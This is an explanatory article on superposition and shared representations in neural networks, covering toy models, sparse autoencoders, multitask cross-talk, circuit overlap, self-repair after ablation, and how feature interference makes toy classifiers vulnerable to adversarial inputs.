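# Do shared internal representations force neural networks to trade capability against robustness?

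## What it means for a network to share representations

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and on a given input every neuron takes a value, called its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space. The weights between layers determine how strongly each neuron affects the neurons after it, and training adjusts these weights.

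Most parts of a trained neural network serve more than one function. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and the same components can be used for many tasks. This sharing lets a network of limited size do more, but it also gives AI safety researchers a reason to worry. If many functions depend on the same parts, a small disturbance aimed at one may disrupt the others, and training that makes a model safer may make it less capable. Whether sharing forces a network to give up robustness for capability depends partly on geometry, meaning how the network fits many properties of its input into one space.

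### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for example that part of an image contains a curve or that a sentence is in French. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. Some neurons in image models come close to this, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that such neurons seem rare in large language models. They therefore treat a feature more generally as a direction in activation space, and its strength as how far the activation vector extends along that direction. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

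Treating each feature as a single direction is an approximation. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature and commit firmly to none of them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that represent days and months as circles, which need a plane rather than a single direction. Most research on overlap still assumes directions because they make the arithmetic simple.

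Let **w**ᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length one, and let fᵢ be the feature's value on the current input. The activation vector is then the sum

**h** = f₁**w**₁ + f₂**w**₂ + f₃**w**₃ + …

To read feature j, a later layer can take the inner product of **h** with **w**ⱼ, that is, multiply matching coordinates and add up the results:

**w**ⱼ · **h** = fⱼ + Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) fᵢ, with the sum running over every i other than j.

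The reading of feature j is its own value plus interference, which is the sum of the other active features' values, each weighted by its overlap with j. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, so it is zero at a right angle, one for identical directions and minus one for opposite ones. If two features overlap by 0.2 and only one is active, at full strength, the inactive feature has a reading of 0.2 instead of 0. A later layer can reduce interference by reading along a direction other than **w**ⱼ, but no linear readout can recover every feature exactly when the features vary independently and outnumber the dimensions.

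There would be no interference if all the directions were at right angles, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. Shi and colleagues calculate the minimum overlap when there are more. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane, that total is 7.5, an average of 0.375 for each of the twenty pairs. Overlaps can be much smaller in large spaces. Ten thousand directions in a thousand dimensions can have a typical overlap of about 0.03. Superposition means using such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

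### A toy model of packing

That such an arrangement is possible does not mean that training will find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a very small network and artificial data whose features they knew in advance. Each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features **f** through a narrow bottleneck **h**, which has fewer entries than **f**, and then tries to restore the list:

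**h** = W**f**, and then **f**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

The columns of the weight matrix W are the feature directions, and **b** is a list of adjustable offsets (biases). The network applies the readout formula, adds an offset to each reading, and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between **f** and **f**′, with more weight on the features that the experimenters declared important.

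With the same architecture of five features and a two-dimensional bottleneck, a network keeps more features when they are rarer. When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

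Shi and colleagues use a small example to show why rarity has this effect. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, must fit into a single number. One option is to store the first feature and always report the second as absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. The other is to point them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read the first feature from positive values of h and the second from negative ones. This works whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, which happens with probability p², they cancel and the readout misses both, giving a squared error of 2. The expected error is therefore 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. For features that are active one time in a hundred, the expected error is 0.0002 instead of 0.01.

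The cutoff at zero is essential here. A purely linear readout of the same number explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become. Elhage and colleagues also find that a linear version of their toy model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, because the interference adds more error than representing the extra feature removes. With ReLU, interference that pushes an absent feature's reading below zero adds no error. A negative offset can also cancel small positive interference, although it reduces the genuine readings too.

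Errors can still arise when features occur together. Suppose three features are represented by directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. ReLU recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, exactly like an input with no features, so no decoder could tell the two apart. A packed code can thus be accurate on nearly all the inputs a network normally receives but fail on rare combinations of features. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues also examined a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network errs although the correct answer stays the same. They say it is very unclear what to generalise from these toy models to real networks.

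### Looking for features in trained networks

Experimenters choose the features in a toy model, but nobody has a list of the features in a real network, and looking at individual neurons is a poor substitute for one. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Superposition produces such neurons, but they also have other causes. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons will respond to both features without any interference. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, discuss another case, dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. Earlier work found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, since features have to spread across several neurons to remain available when some are switched off. Yet Bereska and colleagues estimated that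 dropout reduced the number of features by up to half in their small networks, presumably because the redundant copies use up room.

Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the activations of the network they want to study. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the vector by using those numbers as weights in a sum of learned directions, called the dictionary. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers in the list, though some designs cap how many can be nonzero instead of penalising their size. Researchers hope that a dictionary that can rebuild every activation from a few directions at a time will contain the studied network's own features.

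That hope is hard to check, and the results so far are not very encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about twenty active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most frequent ones, and the best recovered 43 percent. On activations from a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. However, in a different experiment, in which Shi and colleagues edited one well-understood circuit, a dictionary with frozen random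 directions did markedly worse than trained ones. So training does add something to the dictionaries, but a good score on the standard tests is weak evidence that a particular direction is a feature of the network.

Counts of features also need care, because they depend on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary under a weak sparsity penalty, but leveled off under a stronger one. They recommend comparing networks only under identical autoencoder settings. A claim based on such counts that one network has "more superposition" than another is therefore relative to those settings.

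### Reuse and superposition

Two functions can share parts of a network for different reasons. One is reuse, in which one feature or circuit (the subset of components and connections that carries out a task) serves several tasks because they need the same computation. *a geometric calculator*, a case study by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the language model Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result back to February. It seems to use the same addition module for several other tasks with a similar structure.

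In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together, so the overlap seldom does any harm. For example, a language model might assign overlapping directions to mentions of Martin Luther King and to clauses describing music, even though neither feature helps to compute the other.

Olah (2023) makes much the same distinction in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, using neurons that represent coloured shapes. In one scheme, which Olah calls composition, each colour and each shape has its own neuron, so the "green" neuron helps represent both green circles and green squares. In another, four neurons represent sixteen coloured shapes by giving each an arbitrary pattern of activity, just as four bits can encode sixteen numbers. This uses fewer neurons, but a linear readout can no longer pick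 out most of the colours or shapes. Olah argues that the two strategies compete because features that combine freely use up the possible patterns of activity, leaving none for the second strategy. They can coexist when only a few features are active at once, and real networks probably contain both.

The difference matters most when trying to remove the sharing. A wider layer could in principle give two packed features separate directions without degrading either one. Separating two tasks that both rely on the addition module, however, would mean building the module twice or doing without it in one of them. Finding that the same neurons are active in two tasks, or measuring how much their circuits overlap, is not enough to show which kind of sharing is present.

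### Which sparsity, and robustness to what

The word "sparse" describes at least three things in this literature, and they relate differently to superposition. Feature sparsity is a property of the data and means that each feature is rarely active. The toy model shows that packing features together is more beneficial when they are rarer. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on a given input. Some architectures enforce a version of it, notably mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each input. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if only active neurons required computation, a network could replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones without using more computation, and they predicted less superposition in such models. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction. Weight sparsity means that most connections are exactly zero. Its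 advocates expect it to reduce overlap because a neuron with few connections can take part in only a few computations. "Sparsity causes superposition" can therefore be true of features even if sparse weights reduce it.

Robustness, the ability to keep the right behaviour under a disturbance, also depends on the kind of disturbance. An adversarial input shifts the activations without changing the weights, and a network is robust to it if small shifts don't change the output. Further training changes the weights themselves, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may stop refusing them after someone trains it on an unrelated task. If an update changes how a layer responds along **w**ᵢ but not along the perpendicular directions, overlap between features i and j makes the response to feature j change too, in proportion to **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ. The third kind of disturbance is deleting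 neurons or connections, to shrink the model or to find out what those parts do.

A network can be robust to one kind of disturbance and not another. Storing each feature across many neurons protects it against the loss of any single neuron, but gives little protection against an input that shifts all the copies together. Evidence about adversarial images therefore doesn't establish whether the effects of safety training will persist through later training, even if both problems involve overlapping directions.

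### Three claims about sharing and brittleness

The weakest claim is that networks with more overlap, or more reuse, tend to break more easily. A correlation across networks would support this, but a narrow layer or a difficult dataset could increase both sharing and brittleness without either causing the other.

A stronger claim is that sharing causes brittleness. To support it, an experimenter has to change the amount of sharing, hold the rest of the network as constant as possible, and see whether robustness changes. This is difficult in practice because the obvious ways to reduce overlap, such as widening a layer or altering the data, change other things too. Even a clean result would have limited scope, because overlap might be enough to make one network fragile while other networks are fragile for unrelated reasons. Discussing adversarial inputs, Shi and colleagues separate whether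 superposition is sufficient to produce vulnerability in a particular setting from whether it is necessary.

Only the strongest claim, that sharing makes brittleness unavoidable, would force a trade between capability and robustness. For it to be true, a network of a given size must be unable to reach a given level of capability without sharing, and every way of arranging the shared parts must cause damage. The bound on total overlap shows that feature directions must overlap once features outnumber dimensions, but it does not show that this overlap harms the network's behaviour. The same overlap can be harmless or serious depending on which features occur together and how later layers use them. The bound also takes the number of dimensions as fixed. A larger network costs more but has room to spread out packed features or hold a second copy of a reused circuit, so any claim that the trade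 is unavoidable must be tied to a specific network size and cost.

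## What networks gain from sharing, and whether shared circuits break more easily

Networks often share representations between tasks, even when they have room to keep the tasks separate, because sharing speeds up learning. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, measured both the faster learning and the loss of multitasking ability that comes with it. They wanted to explain why people can talk to a friend while walking through a crowd but struggle to do mental arithmetic while making a shopping list. They suspected that tasks interfere with each other when they depend on the same internal representations, and they tested this in small artificial networks.

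### Faster learning at the cost of cross-talk

Each network has 45 input units for a stimulus and nine more that indicate which task to perform. Both sets feed a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which feeds 15 output units in three groups of five. For each task, the network has to use five of the stimulus values to activate the correct unit in one output group. All nine tasks use the same rule to map five values to the correct unit, so they differ only in which values and which output group they use.

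Musslick and colleagues varied how many stimulus values tasks with different output groups shared, from none to all five, and trained 100 networks at each of the six levels. They then switched on two task units at once and measured accuracy as the correct unit's share of the total activation in its group, averaged over the two tasks. Five equally active units would therefore score 20 percent. When tasks shared more inputs, the networks developed more similar representations and did worse at running two tasks together.

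*Geometry of Shared Representations* (Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows why. Suppose a network receives a coloured word and can respond to either the colour or the word, by speaking or by pointing. It learns fastest by using one representation of the colour and one of the word, each connected to both kinds of response. If it then has to name the colour while pointing according to the word, both representations and both responses are active, so the colour also affects the pointing and the word also affects the speech, which is called cross-talk. Using a separate copy of the colour or word for each task prevents cross-talk but takes longer to learn. In the paper's experiments, networks that had practised tasks one at a time had a mean squared error of 0.31 to 0.33 on five simultaneous tasks, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for networks that had practised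 them together.

To test whether sharing itself makes tasks hard to combine, Musslick and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the starting weights, making the initial representations of related tasks more or less similar. Networks that started with more similar representations also ended with more similar ones. They needed fewer training steps when the tasks had all their inputs in common, but they were worse at running two tasks at once. When the tasks had fewer inputs in common, the gain in training speed shrank, but the networks were still worse at multitasking. Because the architecture and the tasks stayed fixed, this is good evidence that sharing itself causes the cross-talk.

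The same team derived the trade-off exactly for a simplified network with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. The designer sets switches that let through only the groups a task needs. If all the tasks that read one input group use the same weights, those weights get practice from M tasks, and learning is √M times faster than for one task alone. To run Q tasks at once, the designer has to divide the outputs into Q sets, each with its own hidden neurons. Each set of weights then gets practice from only M/Q tasks. The number of training steps t needed to learn everything follows

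t² ∝ Q/M

With nine input groups, a fully shared network learns three times as fast as a fully separated one, but it can run only one task at a time instead of nine.

A larger network doesn't automatically avoid this problem. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) describes how even modest sharing severely limits the number of tasks a network can run at once, and *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) notes that this number depends little on network size. Extra neurons help only if training uses them to separate the tasks. Training on one task at a time doesn't encourage this separation, but other training regimes can. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images, and controlled how much the networks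 shared by training them on single or simultaneous tasks.

Separating representations slowed learning in Musslick and colleagues' experiments. All their networks trained until they reached the same low error on single tasks, so separation did not make them less capable in the end. Cross-talk is a narrow kind of fragility, since a network that performs its tasks one at a time avoids it.

### How packing features can lower the loss

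Another gain comes from superposition, which lets a layer of fixed width represent more features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that this helps explain scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss (average prediction error) falls regularly as the model grows. "Robust" in their title means the law holds for many kinds of data. They did not test resistance to attack or damage.

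Liu and colleagues adapted Elhage and colleagues' toy model by giving its features different frequencies and adding a way to control how many features the network keeps. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, and enough of it makes the network drop its rarer features. Liu and colleagues also used a reversed version that pushes each feature's vector towards length one, so the network keeps nearly all its features.

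When the network keeps only the most frequent features, the loss comes from the ones it drops. The benefit of a wider layer depends on how common those dropped features are, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. When the network keeps nearly all features, the loss comes mainly from interference and falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the layer's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

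The 1/m follows from the bound on total overlap given earlier. Averaged over all ordered pairs of d directions, the squared overlap is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

This is close to 1/m when d is much larger than m. For 50,000 directions, the minimum average is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Because the loss squares the error in each reading, doubling the width roughly halves the loss from interference.

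Training still has to find an arrangement close to the minimum. In the toy networks, it did so for the more frequent features, but the rare ones overlapped more. If feature frequencies fall steeply enough from common to rare, the loss falls faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues found this by experiment but could not derive exactly where it begins.

They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, and took its direction from the output head, the final weight matrix that gives every possible next token a score. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

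L = C/m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Published results for Chinchilla, another family of language models, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

An exponent near 1 fits Liu and colleagues' explanation but does not establish it. They measured overlap only in the output head, whereas a model does most of its computation in earlier layers, where features need not correspond to tokens. But the loss depends on the whole model, and wider models are usually deeper too. The researchers argue that the loss from limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they could not measure it separately. They also mention a rival theory that predicts the same 1/width law, in which many parameters do the same job and their errors average out. They think this theory applies mainly to models with excess capacity.

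If they are right, removing superposition from a model without widening it would make it less capable. Among their toy networks of equal width, those with more superposition had lower loss, and they suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. Widening a layer, by contrast, reduces both the typical overlap between two features and the loss.

### What overlapping circuits show

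Researchers usually look for sharing between tasks in a language model by studying circuits. A circuit can consist of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one that identifies who receives something in a sentence and one that names the colour of an object. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that the two circuits shared 78 percent of their attention heads.

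The heads might be ones that almost every task needs, so sharing them doesn't prove that the model uses one algorithm for both tasks. Li and Subramani tested this by including unrelated tasks. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They scored how much every unit contributed to the answer on each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of those examples. They then ablated the circuit (switched off its units) and measured the loss of accuracy on new examples.

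When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method, edge attribution patching, and 5.4 points with another, relevance patching. When the units were individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

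An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can appear to share a block while using different neurons in it. Superposition can also make tasks appear to share a component when they use different features in it. Other components do serve many tasks, but in a general way. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Adding numbers and answering science questions may both require such a head without being similar computations.

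Looking at neurons doesn't settle the matter either, because a neuron-level circuit can be specific to a task while leaving out most of what the model uses on any one question. With edge attribution patching, a task's circuit contained a median of 3.9 percent of the neurons selected on a single example, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and blocks. Results were similar to those for neurons when Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B as the units.

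The measured overlap also depends on the scoring method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no common components) to 1 (identical circuits). Circuits for different tasks, both found with edge attribution patching, overlapped by 0.56. A figure such as 78 percent means little without the unit of analysis, the method and a comparison with unrelated tasks.

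Li and Subramani's ablations show one risk of sharing. For each pair of tasks, they removed the components common to both circuits and, separately, those found in only one. Removing the common components did the most damage on every task except addition, so damage to shared parts can affect many abilities at once. This doesn't mean shared parts are easier to damage. Many of them may also be whole MLP blocks, whose removal could do more harm simply because they are large.

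### Using one circuit consistently

Reuse may even make a model more reliable. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, examined whether models generalise better when they use the same circuit across different versions of a task. Sun scores each connection in a model by the average change in performance when that connection alone is ablated, then ranks the connections by score for each version of the task. A model's circuit is stable if the rankings for different versions are, on average, highly correlated.

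Sun sorted addition problems for Gemma 2 2B into 64 types by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. The model's circuits for these types fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number mostly belonged to a different family from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order, differing by more than 20 percent in some cases. This is what one would expect if the model had learned several partial methods for addition instead of a general one.

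A high correlation is not always desirable, as Sun found by testing phi-1.5, a small language model, on Boolean expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, parentheses cannot change the answer, yet the model used a different circuit when they were present, and its performance fell by 40 percent. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its performance stayed steady. Reuse seems to help when two cases need the same computation, and separate circuits are appropriate when they don't.

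These results are correlations, because Sun did not make a model use one circuit and then check whether its accuracy improved. The closest attempt used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This raised both accuracy and circuit stability in two larger models judging whether statements about sports were plausible. But writing out the reasoning changes much more than the circuit, and the "versions" of the task were random portions of one dataset. The evidence casts doubt on the idea that reusing circuits generally makes models brittle, but it is too weak to show that reuse makes them robust.

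### Brittleness from a failure to share

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, go further and suggest that ordinary training produces too little reuse. They hypothesize that networks tend to learn "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured when the network uses several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, such as counting bricks one way and apples another. It is entangled when functions that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. Fracture is a lack of reuse and entanglement is unwanted sharing, so on this view a network can share both too little and too much at once.

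Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour. They started with a network that draws a nearly symmetrical skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked and letting an evolutionary algorithm vary them. They then used ordinary gradient descent to train a second network of the same architecture to draw exactly the same skull.

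The two networks produced matching pictures in very different ways. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later layers used it for both sides of the skull. The trained network built the two sides separately, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network often had an orderly effect, such as opening the mouth or closing one eye, whereas in the trained network it nearly always distorted the picture and broke the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found similar differences when they changed many weights together in random directions.

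This shows that two networks can behave identically on every input and still differ greatly in how they respond to changes in their weights. It doesn't show that reuse caused the difference, because the evolved network also had a different history. It grew from a smaller network, people selected its ancestors for many reasons, and symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced larger and apparently messier networks when given a fixed picture to copy. They think this suggests that the lack of a fixed goal may matter more than the algorithm.

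The evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. It might have learned a single way to count, or enough separate ways to cover all the usual cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. The toy networks described earlier packed features together simply because the features were rare and outnumbered the dimensions, so fractured and entangled circuitry can't be the whole explanation for superposition, though Kumar and colleagues also suggest that it is probably a cause.

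### Damage and self-repair

Removing part of a network is different from slightly changing a few weights. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that small sets of neurons can be essential to a language model. Switching off any one of these neurons had little effect. As the researchers switched off more, the six models they plotted performed almost normally until the set reached a certain size, then collapsed suddenly. The critical neurons were mostly in MLP blocks in the outer layers, and they supported basic language processing rather than particular tasks.

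A small group of neurons can thus be a weak point for the whole model, even though the model tolerates the loss of any one of them. The experiment does not show whether heavy reuse causes this weakness, because it did not compare models that share more with models that share less. Reuse is a plausible cause, since general language processing is useful for almost every task. But a model could also collapse if the critical neurons carried no overlapping features and each did a single job that every answer required.

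Other parts of a network can be removed with little effect. In a small test model from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), removing all eight attention heads from a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average across the layers tested. One reason is that many networks add each block's output to a running total that also passes directly to later layers, so information can still get through when a block is missing.

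When part of a network is removed, later parts may also compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews earlier work on how this happens. In the circuit that identifies who receives something, certain attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. When researchers removed these heads, a backup head took over some of their work, and heads that normally make the right name less likely had less effect. Other studies attributed part of the repair to layer normalisation, which rescales activations, and to a few neurons that partly undo the effect of the removal.

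Self-repair has limits. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers sometimes restored a prediction that was harmed at the skipped layer, but typically not when that layer was an early one in a model called TabPFN 2.5. The type of damage also matters. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block from an image model with equally large disturbances unrelated to what the block had computed. How much the model compensated depended on what the block contributed and could not be explained by the size of the disturbance alone.

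Self-repair also complicates the evidence from circuits. If a backup takes over when researchers remove a component, accuracy barely changes and the component looks unimportant, even though the model normally relies on it. Sun's scores are vulnerable to this problem because they come from removing one connection at a time. Li and Subramani remove whole circuits, which may remove some backups too, but a backup outside the circuit can still hide part of the damage.

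A backup head is a second mechanism for a job the model can already do, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues call fracture. The backup head helps when the main head fails. But if further training corrects a model's arithmetic in physics problems, a separate mechanism for arithmetic in calculus may still produce the same errors as before. Duplication can therefore make a network more tolerant of damage but also harder to correct.

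## How overlapping features expose a network to adversarial inputs

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a truck as a car. Researchers have found such adversarial examples for essentially every type of neural network, but they have not agreed on why they exist. Superposition is one candidate explanation, because interference stays small only for the combinations of features that normally occur in a network's inputs, and an attacker can choose other combinations.

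### How small changes add up

On an ordinary input, interference adds little to the reading of feature j, because few other features are active and their overlaps with j have mixed signs. But an attacker can raise the features that overlap positively with j and lower those that overlap negatively, so that every change increases the reading of j.

Suppose 400 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If the attacker changes each by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the reading of j, the reading rises by 400 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.2. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically move the reading by only about 0.01.

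Researchers often limit an attack by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If S is the sum of the squared overlaps between j and all other features, the best attack of length ε moves the reading of j by

ε√(1 + S)

The 1 in the formula comes from changing feature j itself. When d features share m dimensions as evenly as possible, S is (d − m)/m for every feature, so the formula becomes ε√(d/m). With 100 features in 20 dimensions, an attack can move any reading about 2.2 times as far as it could without overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the damage can compound in a deep network, because each layer passes its false readings to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlap again.

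A network with four classes and two dimensions shows how this produces a wrong answer. Each input is the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network represents classes 1 and 3 by opposite directions on one axis, and classes 2 and 4 by opposite directions on the other. The reading for class 1 is therefore the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the reading for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. The attacker changes each input by 0.03.

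| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reading before | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Evidence after | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Reading after | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

The network now picks class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Class 1's lead over class 2 has fallen by 0.12, from 0.10 to −0.02. Half of that fall comes from changing the evidence for classes 1 and 2, and half from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which is irrelevant to whether class 1 has more evidence than class 2.

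With four dimensions, each class can have its own perpendicular direction, and the reading for each class equals the evidence for it. The same attack then leaves class 1 ahead by 0.57 to 0.53. A more effective attack of the same length would change only the evidence for classes 1 and 2, but class 1 would still be ahead by about 0.015. To change the network's answer to class 2, the attacker would have to give class 2 more evidence than class 1, and class 2 would then be the correct answer.

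### Vulnerability rises as superposition forms

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in their toy model, which compresses a list of features and then restores it. They limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, but when features were very rare, the ReLU outputs were zero about 99 percent of the time, so the gradient was usually zero too. They therefore calculated the best attack on each output feature and used the most harmful one.

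As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data, the model that does best on sparse inputs uses superposition and so may remain vulnerable.

An earlier experiment varied superposition by changing how rare the features were, which also changed the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis repeated it with 100 features in 20 dimensions, training 30 models at different levels of feature sparsity, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. They argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, hide part of the effect, because when fewer features are active, fewer outputs are above the ReLU cutoff and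 a small change to the input has fewer ways to affect the result.

The relationship between features per dimension and vulnerability was less consistent when Gorton and Lewis used a different attack, which adds a little noise and then takes one step in the direction that most increases the error. Vulnerability still rose overall, but it dropped sharply when the features settled into opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this drop. Part of the reason may be that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, and ReLU removes the negative value that this overlap causes. The drop shows that the number of features per dimension does not fully determine how vulnerable a network is.

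### Predicting an attack from the geometry

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out which attack a network is vulnerable to, given how its features are arranged. Their toy classifiers resemble the four-class example. One or more inputs carry evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. One linear layer compresses the inputs into m dimensions, and a second converts the result into scores for k classes. Because the researchers know the rule, they can recalculate the correct answer after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

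Let **v**ᵢ be the direction that represents input i in the compressed layer, and **w**_c the direction along which the network reads the score for class c. Changing each input i by δᵢ shifts the activation vector by the sum of δᵢ**v**ᵢ. The score of the target class t therefore rises, relative to the score of the original class s, by

Σ δᵢ **v**ᵢ · (**w**ₜ − **w**ₛ)

For an attack of fixed length, this sum is largest when every δᵢ is proportional to the number that multiplies it:

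δᵢ ∝ **v**ᵢ · (**w**ₜ − **w**ₛ)

For an attack from class 1 to class 2 in the four-class example, the multipliers are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which gives the attack in the table. The formula also explains why adversarial changes can look arbitrary. The best attack changes the evidence for an unrelated class whenever that class overlaps unequally with the original and target classes.

Stevinson and colleagues give a three-class example in which vulnerability to attack depends on how the class directions are arranged as well as how much they overlap. Classes 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions in a plane. If class 3 points midway between them, it overlaps equally with both, and changing the evidence for class 3 doesn't help an attack from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 instead points midway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, lowering the evidence for class 3 both weakens class 1 and strengthens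 class 2. The two arrangements have the same total squared overlap, but an attack of a given length can shift the balance between classes 1 and 2 about 1.4 times as far in the second arrangement.

To check the formula, Stevinson and colleagues attacked their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that takes repeated small steps to increase the network's error while keeping the total change to the input within a limit. They compared each successful attack with the predicted one using cosine similarity, which also measures the overlap between two features. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about 0. Adding a ReLU to the output barely changed the results in the two larger networks. Two attacks that do not use the network's gradients matched the prediction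 less closely. In a test on the largest network, they scored 0.79 and 0.55, while PGD scored 0.97.

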